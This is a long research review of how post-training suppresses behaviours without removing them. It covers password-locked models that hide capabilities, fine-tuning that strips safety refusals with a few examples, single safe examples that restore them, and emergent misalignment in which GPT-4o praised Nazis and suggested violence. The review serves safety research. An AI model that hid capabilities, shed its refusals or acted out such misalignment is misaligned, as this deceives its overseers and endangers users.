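Post-training may suppress a behaviour without removing it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts containing many examples of behaviours that post-training had suppressed. The behaviours re-emerged, and a formula that treats the model as a Bayesian learner accurately predicted when. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the behaviours must have been in the model already. How often a model shows a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how prepared it is for that behaviour.

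Finally, counts of gradient steps aren't comparable with counts of trials. In one trial, a rat meets a cue, does something and suffers a consequence. A gradient step averages over a batch of examples, the same example can appear a hundred times, and each demonstration contains the complete response the model should give. The experimenter also chooses the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, whereas nobody can set how much a rat learns from one bout of illness. Even between two models, counts of steps are comparable only if the rest of the procedure is the same.

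### Bits for and against a behaviour

An idealised learner can show why the number of examples needed varies so much. The learner starts with some odds between two hypotheses, that it should show the new behaviour or that it should carry on as before. It then uses Bayes' rule to update those odds with each example.

An example supplies 3 bits if it is 2³, or 8, times as probable on the first account as on the second. The odds multiply from one example to the next, so their logarithms add:

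log₂(odds after *n* examples) = log₂(odds before) + *n* × (bits per example)

The behaviour becomes more likely than not once the examples have supplied more bits in its favour than there were against it at the start. The number of examples needed is therefore roughly the initial bits against the behaviour divided by the bits each example supplies.

If a behaviour has prior odds of 1 to 1,000 (about 10 bits against) and each example adds 3 bits of evidence for it, three examples bring the odds to 512 to 1,000, and a fourth brings them to about 4 to 1 in favour. If the prior odds are 1 to 10³⁰ (about 99.7 bits against), the learner needs 34 examples before the odds favour the behaviour. The second behaviour starts out less likely by a factor of 10²⁷, but it needs fewer than ten times as many examples.

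The bits per example matter just as much:

| Prior odds | Bits against | Examples needed at 0.1 bits each | At 3 bits each | At 12 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 10.0 | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 to 10³⁰ | 99.7 | 997 | 34 | 9 |

The learner picks up the wildly improbable behaviour from 9 very diagnostic examples, but needs 100 weakly diagnostic ones to pick up the merely unusual behaviour. So when a model changes after a handful of examples, we can't tell from the number of examples alone whether the behaviour was already fairly likely or the examples were unusually diagnostic.

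A diagnostic example is one that would be surprising if the learner were meant to carry on as before. An ordinary assistant almost never answers in rhyming couplets, so a single reply in couplets is strong evidence that something has changed. A reply slightly shorter than usual is weak evidence, because ordinary replies vary in length. Ten near-copies of one example supply much less than ten times the evidence, measured in bits, because after the first copy the others are unsurprising whether or not the learner is meant to change.

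Language models routinely give individual replies probabilities as low as 1 in 10³⁰. A 100-token reply has about that probability if the model gives each token a probability of 1/2. A behaviour such as rhyming covers an enormous number of possible replies, so it can be common even when each of those replies is rare. The bits against a behaviour are therefore usually far fewer than the bits of loss on any one example of it.

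Fine-tuning only resembles this kind of updating. A Bayesian learner gains nothing from seeing the same example twice, but in Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on a single mathematics problem kept improving the model for well over a thousand steps. Gradient descent doesn't assign a probability to each account, and the size of its updates depends on the learning rate as well as on the evidence. It can also lower the loss by memorising the examples, which corresponds to neither account.

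The Bayesian picture probably fits better when the examples are in the prompt, which is the setting for which Arora and colleagues derived their formula. In experiments with small GPT-2 models, the formula was as accurate as earlier ones, and its terms have interpretable meanings, such as the prior probability of each task and how efficiently the model learns from examples. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures learning from a prompt and fine-tuning on the same scale, in bits, but it also cites an experiment in which models given information in the prompt drew several kinds of inference more flexibly than models fine-tuned on the same data. Dividing the bits against a behaviour by the bits per example is best treated as a rough guide to why small signals sometimes suffice, and it won't predict how many examples a given model will need.

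### Excess description length

The idealisation uses the prior odds and the bits per example, which nobody can measure directly in a real model. Calculating excess description length (EDL) requires only the losses that a training run already produces.

Donoway and colleagues derive it from a story about two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on every detail of how to train it. Alice has a set of questions and their answers, while Bob has only the questions. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same fine-tuned model she has, but sending billions of weights would mean transmitting a lot of data, so she sends the answers one at a time.

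For each question, both copies of the model give the same probabilities to the possible answers. Alice uses those probabilities to encode the answer, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on it. Bob decodes the answer, and both of them train their copies on it before moving to the next question. As the model gets better at predicting the answers, they take fewer bits to send. The total number of bits is the sum of the losses on each example just before the model trained on it.

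Some of that bill bought no learning. Even the finished model finds new answers from the same source a little surprising, and its average loss on them, the test loss, is the price of what remains unpredictable. Taking that price off for every example leaves the part that made the model better:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before training on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the final test loss.

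Two invented cases show how much EDL can vary. In the first, a model trains on four examples with losses of 6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits, and its final test loss is 0.1 bits. The losses total 6.8 bits, and subtracting 4 × 0.1 gives an EDL of 6.4 bits, nearly all of it from the first example. In the second, the loss falls linearly from 6 to 0.1 bits over 1,000 examples, and the final test loss is also 0.1 bits. The average loss is 3.05 bits, so the total is 3,050 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 gives an EDL of about 2,950 bits. Both models improved from 6 bits to 0.1, but the second absorbed about 460 times as much information.

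Memorising the training set does not raise EDL. If the answers are random, with *k* equally likely options, encoding each one takes log₂ *k* bits the first time it appears in training. The test loss can't fall below log₂ *k* either, so the difference is zero on average, however well the model memorises. EDL can be negative if training continues until the model gets worse on new examples. Later epochs affect EDL only through the final test loss. They add nothing to the sum of losses because Bob has all the answers after the first pass.

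The measure can also mislead because it depends on the training procedure. Donoway and colleagues prove this with an example in which one run uses a tenth of the other's learning rate. Both runs can end at the same test loss, but the slower one has higher losses along the way and so a higher EDL. My second invented case could therefore describe a hard behaviour, or an easy one trained with too low a learning rate.

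EDL is also an average over all the inputs in the test. A rule that saves 5 bits on one prompt in 1,000 improves the average by only 0.005 bits per example. A dangerous behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances could easily be missed, so a safety test should use the prompts on which the behaviour would occur.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that every bit Alice sends encodes an answer and none encodes a weight, so EDL shouldn't be read as the number of bits now stored in the weights. They study the regret, a similar measure that subtracts the final model's loss on the training answers instead of the test loss. If the model in the first invented case ends up predicting its four training answers perfectly, the regret is 6.8 bits and the EDL is 6.4. For models that fit their training data almost perfectly, they prove that the average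 regret is an upper bound on the length of a description of the trained weights, given an ideal code for the weights that this procedure tends to produce. The bound doesn't automatically apply to EDL, which uses a different final loss.

### One telling example or many separate concepts

Donoway and colleagues use small imaginary learners to explain when EDL should be low or high. In one case, which they call hypothesis collapse, a learner is considering *m* equally likely rules for answering questions, and it sees one example whose answer fits only one of them. Its uncertainty about the rule drops from log₂ *m* bits to zero, which is a drop of 3 bits if there are eight rules. They suggest that a pretrained model is often in this position. It can already follow any of several rules, and an example only has to indicate which one is wanted.

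Their formal statement, Proposition 5.2, applies only when there are as many rules as answers. It requires that exactly one rule predict the observed answer, and that the *m* rules divide evenly among the *k* possible answers, so that *m*/*k* of them predict each one. Both conditions can hold only if *m*/*k* is 1. Then log₂ *m* equals log₂ *k*, and the proposition's contrast between an answer that takes few bits to specify and a large gain in knowledge disappears.

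One yes-or-no answer can still single out one rule from 1,000, but only if the answer is surprising. If only one rule predicts "yes", the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,000, so that answer takes about 10 bits to send and gives the learner the same amount of information. The answer would nearly always be "no", which eliminates just one rule. On average, the question supplies about 0.01 bits, and no yes-or-no question can average more than 1 bit.

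This limit rarely matters when the answer is a written reply. A 100-token reply can carry dozens of bits, enough to pick out one rule from billions, while a four-option multiple-choice answer carries at most 2 bits on average. Selecting a latent behaviour should therefore take far fewer written demonstrations than multiple-choice answers, even if the behaviour is equally available to the model in both cases.

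Another imaginary learner has to learn *K* separate concepts. Each example illustrates one of them at random, and one example is enough to learn a concept. Because some examples repeat concepts the learner already knows, learning all of them takes about *K* ln *K* examples, or 519 on average when *K* is 100.

Suppose each of the 100 concepts saves 6 bits on the questions that need it. The paper's formula then gives an EDL of about 0.3 bits per example for a training set of 10 examples, a peak of about 1.8 bits at 179 examples, and 0.6 bits at 1,000. The learner absorbs little that generalises from the early examples, because most test questions need concepts it hasn't seen, and the late examples mostly repeat concepts it has already seen.

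The two invented cases from before also differ in how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. If we take the loss on the next example as the test loss at each point, EDL per example in the four-example case is 5.5 bits after one example, about 3 after two and 1.6 after four. In the 1,000-example case, it is 0.03 bits after 10 examples, 0.3 after 100 and 2.95 at the end. Donoway and colleagues propose using this contrast to tell elicitation from teaching. As the training set grows, EDL per example falls from the start in elicitation but can rise before it falls in teaching.

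Formatting can obscure the pattern. A model learning both a new skill and a phrase such as "The answer is" will pick up the phrase first, which produces a brief early burst of learning that has little to do with the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens. This is good advice for studies of capability, but it is harder to follow in studies of behaviour, because a behaviour such as flattery may consist largely of phrasing.

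### Measurements on real models

*Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies EDL to several families of language models and to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to elicit a large share of a model's best performance. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In controlled experiments, this difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge, which is the causal link that the idea of preparedness relies on.

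Donoway and colleagues also report results from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and from a model trained on simple stories. When they shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell almost to zero, as the theory requires. They also measured how much information a small adapter could take in before it did noticeably worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation and above 1 bit in teaching. They leave the theoretical reason for these values open.

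Counting trained parameters gives similar results. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measures how much of the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version can be recovered by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered half of the gap in the most favourable cases, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relationship. A different choice of parameters might do better, so these parameter counts are upper bounds on the minimum needed. Kane and colleagues use random subsets of parameters in a similar way to compare behaviours.

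Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure adaptation by the length of the program it requires, and they also get small numbers. Without adaptation, their three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A 4,358-bit program, about the size of a 90-word paragraph, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The shortest useful programs contained prompts, medium-length ones contained training examples, and the longest contained adapters.

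They also compared different stages of training. The best score they could reach with Olmo3-7B on the mathematics problems was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights. Reaching the pretrained model's best score took a program of about 5 million bits, whereas after post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Post-training therefore greatly reduced the program length needed for good performance, which pretraining had already made possible. Part of that reduction may come from the post-training data, which included the training problems that go with this test.

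These lengths include only the finished program, not the search for it. Someone may try hundreds of prompts or training subsets before finding a short one that works. A behaviour with a short program can therefore still take a lot of computation or skill to elicit, which matters when assessing who could elicit it.

### Capabilities that researchers hid

With all of these measurements, researchers usually conclude that a model already had a capability if it learns it quickly, but in most cases nobody has confirmed this independently. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding capabilities they knew the models had.

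They say a model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that asks for a professional translator's work is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies knowledge the model may lack. A capability is hidden from an auditor who doesn't know the prompt that brings it out.

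Greenblatt and colleagues made password-locked models by fine-tuning a fairly strong model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming problems, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to imitate Pythia-1B when the password was missing. They then tried to recover the strong answers by fine-tuning without the password, and compared the results with how well the locked model did when given the password.

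By the definition above, the hidden capabilities were very well prepared. On tasks with long written answers, a single high-quality demonstration, repeated over many epochs, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it took a few hundred examples to recover most of the hidden performance. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. This is consistent with the amount of information in each, since a few hundred letters carry several hundred bits at most, and a few long solutions could carry about as much.

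The MMLU result shows that the number of examples a model needs is not a direct test for a latent capability. The researchers had used the password to confirm that the model already had the knowledge for every task. Someone who saw only that the model needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples might have concluded that it was learning something new.

The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often well below their performance with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. On one task, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, even training on good reference answers didn't restore full performance. Demonstrations from the strong model that the locked models had learned to imitate brought them close to full performance on every task. The locked models seem to have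 been able to quickly resume a way of answering they already had, but not to fully match a different one.

A recovered capability also spread beyond the training examples. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and recovery transferred well even between programming and mathematics. Transfer often worked when each area had its own password. This looks like hypothesis collapse, with "answer well" and "answer like the weak model" as the main candidate rules. However, demonstrations from an area that the locking hadn't covered weren't very effective at unlocking the rest, which fits this account less well.

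Reinforcement learning was less reliable than demonstrations, because the locked model had to produce good answers by itself before training could make them more likely. It often worked for programming. It worked less well for mathematics, where the model trained to imitate Pythia-1B hardly ever produced a correct solution, and it failed for models that had learned to produce random text without the password. A hidden capability can therefore be easy to elicit with demonstrations even when rewards fail to elicit it, so any claim about preparedness has to name the training procedure.

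In one check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's own answers, which do not directly demonstrate better ones. Correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so some of the change after fine-tuning can come from the training itself rather than from what the examples demonstrate. This is similar to the problem of sensitisation in Garcia's rats. A careful measurement of preparedness therefore needs a control run on uninformative examples.

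How a model came to be locked also affected how much data it needed to unlock. In a separate experiment, very small models learned to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some learned the task properly first and acquired the lock through later fine-tuning, while others trained on locked data from the beginning. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent. Two models with the same capability, locked behind the same password, can therefore differ in how prepared they are to show it.

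Capabilities hidden by something other than a password lock may be harder to bring out. A password lock is a simple rule that a model can switch off as a whole. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained their models to do each task well when the password was present, so the strong answers were probably more salient than a capability left over from pretraining would be. Their finding that one demonstration is often enough therefore probably describes a favourable case.

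## Losing and restoring refusals with a few examples

Like a password lock, refusal training stops a model from giving answers that it could otherwise give. Researchers have measured how little fine-tuning it takes to undo that training and, more recently, to restore the refusals.

The best-known early result is from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, on ten harmful examples. The run lasted five epochs and cost less than $0.20. They tested the model on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and the share it fully carried out rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0% in five gradient steps.

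The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned more than ten particular answers. With 100 harmful examples, the rates were 91.8% and 80.0%. By comparison, developers use thousands or millions of data points to train a model to refuse.

### Losing refusals to harmless data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. After one epoch, compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful compliance.

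Mixing refusals into the training data only partly helped. With 100 safe examples added to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, still far above its starting rate. With Alpaca, 250 safe examples reduced the rate to 21.8%, and using 1,000 did not lower it further.

Later work has found the same effect in newer models. Asif and Amiri fine-tuned two open models on grade-school mathematics and saw refusals weaken substantially, though less than after training on harmful data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that take spoken input, training on selected harmless recordings raised harmful compliance from single-digit percentages to as much as 87.12%.

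The most detailed study is *When Safety Routing Breaks*, by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026). They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, and harmful compliance rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra refusal training beforehand gave little protection. Compliance rose from 0% to 85.7% in a version first trained on 256 additional refusals, and from 0% to 59.6% in one first trained on about 10,000.

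These figures depend heavily on the training procedure. When Guo and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on the same 100 examples, the original Llama model's harmful compliance ended at 2.4%, lower than it had started. The adapter reached 44.8% only with 5,000 examples. Training all the weights also damaged Llama's general abilities, lowering its score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. Such damage is a less plausible explanation for the rise in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's harmful compliance from 7.3% to 63.6%, because its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

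### One safe example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning could restore refusals. They fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful examples, then trained each on a single safe example, in which a user asks how to get round a system's security checks and the assistant briefly declines.

| Model | Harmful compliance at the start | After 100 harmful examples | After one safe example |
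|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Mistral and Qwen ended somewhat below their starting rates, but not near zero. The safe example therefore roughly restored each model's earlier tendency to refuse, rather than making all three equally strict. It worked equally well after 500 or 1,000 harmful examples. It also left other training largely intact. A Llama model that had learned to write database queries from data mixed with harmful examples scored 97.3% on that task before the repair and 97.1% after.

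The models trained on the single example for ten epochs, so they took about ten gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues also chose the example from 256 candidates, using an algorithm to find the one that would best restore the original model's behaviour on harmful requests without disturbing the new task. Choosing one item out of 256 conveys at most 8 bits of information, but the search required harmful requests and a copy of the original model. GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, went from 96.4% to 0.0% with ten safe examples. They used ten only because OpenAI's fine-tuning interface accepts no fewer.

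Every example tried produced most of the effect, though some worked better than others. Zhang and colleagues tried single refusals on different topics with a Llama-2 model that had reached 95.2%. A refusal to help with illegal activity lowered that figure to 0.6%, while one about malware, the least effective, lowered it to 16.4%. Broadly worded refusals lowered it to 0.3% or less.

When the algorithm searched another dataset, it picked an exchange in which a user asks to hear something bad and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand the question. That exchange was also enough to bring Llama-3.1 to 0.0%. It can hardly teach a model which requests are harmful, so the model must already have been able to tell.

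A model could also score 0.0% by refusing too much. Zhang and colleagues' models kept their scores on general knowledge and conversation, so they were not refusing everything. But those tests contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, the kind an overcautious model would wrongly refuse.

Guo and colleagues found that a small number of safety examples also restored refusals lost through harmless fine-tuning. Ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0% in models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples did the same in models fine-tuned on 5,000.

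### A decision in the first few tokens

One explanation is that refusal training mainly changes how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The two differed most in the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

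The pretrained Llama-2-7B could already continue a refusal when given its opening words. On its own, it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% without further training.

A change like this would be easy to undo. Suppose refusal training lowers the probability of a compliant first token from 1/2 to 1/1,000 but doesn't change the probability of the rest of the answer given that token. This makes the full answer 500 times less likely, but the difference is only about 9 bits, all on the first token. A training example with a compliant opening has a loss of about 10 bits on that token, so much of the gradient goes towards reversing the change.

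When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradients were largest on the first few tokens. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original ones. Harmful compliance ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is strong evidence that the opening of a response matters, because the penalty on later tokens was much weaker.

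The same account can explain why refusals return. After harmful fine-tuning, the model is unlikely to open with a refusal, so a single refusal example has a high loss on exactly the tokens that need to change. Guo and colleagues tested the opening separately by starting the replies of their damaged Llama models with "I'm sorry". This reduced harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000 additional refusals, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256, so something beyond the opening had changed in the second model.

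Other training methods can make refusals deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. When they then started the model's replies with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content in 3% to 5% of cases, compared with 42% to 57% before this training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), changing the order of training nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. Shallow refusals therefore result from common training methods and are not an unavoidable consequence of pretraining.

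The model with deeper refusals kept more of them when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove them. Refusals can be removed and restored quickly largely because the model decides whether to refuse in its first few tokens, but that can't be the only reason they are easy to remove.

### A few directions in the weights

Zhang and colleagues explain their result through the gradient, the change to the weights computed from a training example. They split the gradient from a safe example into separate directions, ordered by size. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 20 largest directions accounted for 92% of its total squared size. They call such a gradient low-rank and argue that its main directions are nearly opposite to those of the gradient from harmful examples.

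A low-rank gradient is weak evidence by itself, because each token contributes at most one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, so any short example will have a low-rank gradient whatever its content. The similarity between the weight changes from different refusals is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main directions from one broadly worded refusal overlapped with those from the whole set of safe examples by 0.83 to 0.88 in Llama-3.1 and by 0.90 to 0.94 in Qwen2.5. If most refusals change the weights in the same direction, the first one produces most of the effect.

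Zhang and colleagues also restored refusals by applying the correction directly, using only the 20 largest directions. Correction strengths between 1.0 and 1.2 worked best. At strengths well below 0.8, the model still often complied with harmful requests, and above 1.2 it refused harmless ones.

The overlap between examples is a more likely explanation for how quickly refusals can be restored than opposed gradients are. Opposed gradients are consistent with both the loss of refusals after training on harmful data and their return, but some opposition is unavoidable. The probabilities of all possible openings add up to 1, so training that makes "Sorry" more likely after a harmful request must make the alternatives less likely. The same would hold for any two competing replies, including ones that take thousands of examples to learn.

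Opposing gradients are a weaker explanation for lost refusals when the training data is harmless. If refusals were lost because some harmless examples have gradients that oppose refusing, leaving those examples out should prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched that of a harmful example, and trained Llama-3.1 on the 100 that matched least. Harmful compliance still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. A second ranking method gave 66.7%. In the version of the model with about 10,000 additional refusals, the examples this method ranked as safer did more damage than random ones. Conflict between gradients can make the loss worse, but refusals can weaken a lot even when there is little conflict.

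Some of the loss may come from weight changes unrelated to what the training data teach. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) repairs fine-tuned models by removing the part of the weight change that looks like random noise. This restored refusals that Llama models had lost, without using any safety data. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a more targeted repair, which writes the original model's refusal direction back into the weights. Both methods rely on the original model, so they don't show that the fine-tuned model still had everything it needed to refuse. But the first method's success suggests that the damage was largely separate from what the models had learned.

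### A pull back towards pretraining

A third explanation is that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data, and derive a rule for what happens when a small new dataset disturbs it. The fit to each earlier dataset gets worse roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

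size₁ × (loss of fit)₁ ≈ size₂ × (loss of fit)₂

If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the refusal data, a small disturbance would harm the model's fit to the refusal data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same force.

The researchers tested the idea on pretrained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They first trained the models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster before levelling off. Training on positive and then negative film reviews produced the same pattern. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

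Ji and colleagues also took snapshots of models during fine-tuning and trained each snapshot on the answers of another. Training a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers always produced a lower training loss than the reverse, but some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The earlier snapshots' answers may also have been easier to predict.

A larger gap in the theory is that it describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas real models go through pretraining, refusal training and fine-tuning in turn. The theory also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as its main theoretical limitation.

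A tendency to revert to pretrained behaviour would explain why refusals are easy to lose, but not why one safe example was enough to restore them. The pretrained Llama-2 complied with most harmful requests, so restoring refusals should go against that tendency.

The rule about dataset sizes can be extended to explain why refusals return. A model that has lost its refusals was trained on an enormous pretraining corpus, then a much smaller set of refusals, and then perhaps 100 harmful examples. If the effects of the smallest dataset are the first to be undone, the next change to the model should mostly reverse the harmful fine-tuning. This extended rule, that small amounts of training are easy to reverse whatever they taught, is plausible, but it is no longer specific to pretraining.

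In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to be safe and then unsafe, and in other runs to misbehave and then behave well. The effects of both kinds of training faded quickly, and a few training steps on ordinary data largely removed the misbehaviour.

They then trained the models a third time, on the data from the first stage. They compared models whose behaviour had returned to about the same level after the second stage, and those with more training in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster. Huang and colleagues point out that elasticity doesn't explain this, because the models behaved alike before the third stage and differed only in their training history. The finding does fit the one-example result, since Zhang and colleagues' models had already learned to refuse before the harmful fine-tuning. It also resembles preparedness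 in the original sense, with earlier training taking the place of evolution.

A formula in Huang and colleagues' paper may also explain why refusals can collapse so suddenly. It multiplies each step's effect by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of an aligned reply. This factor is about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99 and peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. A model should therefore change slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, much as Llama-2 did in its six steps from 1.5% to 87.9%. Huang and colleagues could not measure the formula's other terms in a large model, so their experiments only show that it gives the right general pattern.

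Models trained to refuse with a fixed template lost their refusals faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when both started out equally safe and the new fine-tuning data had nothing to do with safety.

### Harmful content, compliance or a thin suppression

The ease of change in both directions fits hypothesis collapse, here as a choice between two responses that the model already has available.

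There is direct evidence that a model keeps what it needs for refusing after harmful fine-tuning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using a chat model's activations, then applied it to the same model after harmful fine-tuning. Across six models, it rated a random harmful request as more harmful than a random harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time. A classifier using only the words of the requests did so about 84% of the time, so vocabulary accounts for part of this result. Pretrained models without any refusal training separated the requests almost as well as the chat models, so this ability comes largely from pretraining.

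Guo and colleagues found that signs of an upcoming refusal still built up across the layers of a damaged model, but signs of compliance built up earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's activations from the undamaged model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Copying that layer would restore most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred, because the model computes its next token directly from it. But copying earlier layers restored less, which suggests that much of the damage lay late in the network.

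These results don't show that pretraining favours harm. If losing refusals quickly were evidence that it does, restoring them quickly would be evidence that pretraining favours refusing. The published numbers also don't allow a fair comparison of how much training each change takes. Ten harmful examples over five steps brought Llama-2 to 50%, and one safe example over about ten steps restored refusals in other models, but the learning rates differed and only the safe example was chosen through an extensive search. The pretrained Llama-2's 68.6% isn't clear evidence that pretraining favours harm either, because requests in ordinary text are often followed by answers, harmful or not.

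It is also unclear what exactly is prepared in the model before fine-tuning. It may be the harmful content itself. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals more on some topics, including malware and fraud, than on others. They suggest that the refusal data or the pretraining data may have covered the topics unevenly. But harmful content can't be the whole explanation, since fine-tuning on a hundred ordinary instructions can produce most of the same effect.

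Another possibility is that the model learns to comply with requests in general. Every example in a dataset like Alpaca shows an assistant doing what the user asked, so a model trained on it might learn to always do so. Harmful examples would remove refusals faster because they show compliance with the kind of request used in the test.

The third possibility is that refusal training only weakly suppresses compliance, so almost any change to the weights can disrupt the suppression. The repair that removes noise supports this view, and so does *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025). *TuCo* splits a chat model's computation into what the pretrained model would have done and what later training added, and finds that the added part contributes less when refusals fail. But disruption doesn't always lead to more compliance. In one case in *Spectral Unforgetting*, ordinary fine-tuning left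 a model refusing every harmful request and raised its score for refusing safe ones from 2.8 to 15.6.

To help separate the last two possibilities, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on helpful answers and another on harmless text with no requests in it, such as encyclopedia articles, keeping the weight change the same size in both. Thin suppression would be the better explanation if refusals weakened equally in both copies, and compliance would be the better one if they weakened only in the first.

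A restored refusal rate should not yet be taken as proof that a model is as safe as before. Huang and colleagues found that models also relearn bad behaviour faster when they have been trained on it earlier. They studied emergent misalignment, in which harmful training on one narrow subject makes a model misbehave broadly. After benign fine-tuning had removed the misbehaviour, a few training steps on the original data brought it back.

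## Emergent misalignment: broad change from narrow data

Emergent misalignment first appeared in an experiment on computer code. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests with Python replies that contained security flaws the assistant didn't mention.

The model learned to write insecure code, but it also became malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. It sometimes suggested violence when users asked how to make money quickly, and it praised Nazis in other answers, although the training data contained nothing of the kind.

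Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned, so the effect depended on both the insecure code and the user not having asked for it.

Later work weakened the evidence from the second control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and then worded the test questions to resemble it, for instance by adding that the user was preparing materials for a class. The share of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the same test. The teaching context therefore seems to have confined GPT-4.1's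 misalignment to similar contexts without preventing it.

Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a pretrained model with no post-training, and it was far stronger when the insecure code came from a speaker labelled as an assistant. With user and assistant labels in the training format, 58.2% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 2.6% after training on secure code. With the neutral labels "User_1" and "User_2", the figures were 5.6% and 1.6%.

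### Why the rate was 20% on some questions and 6% on others

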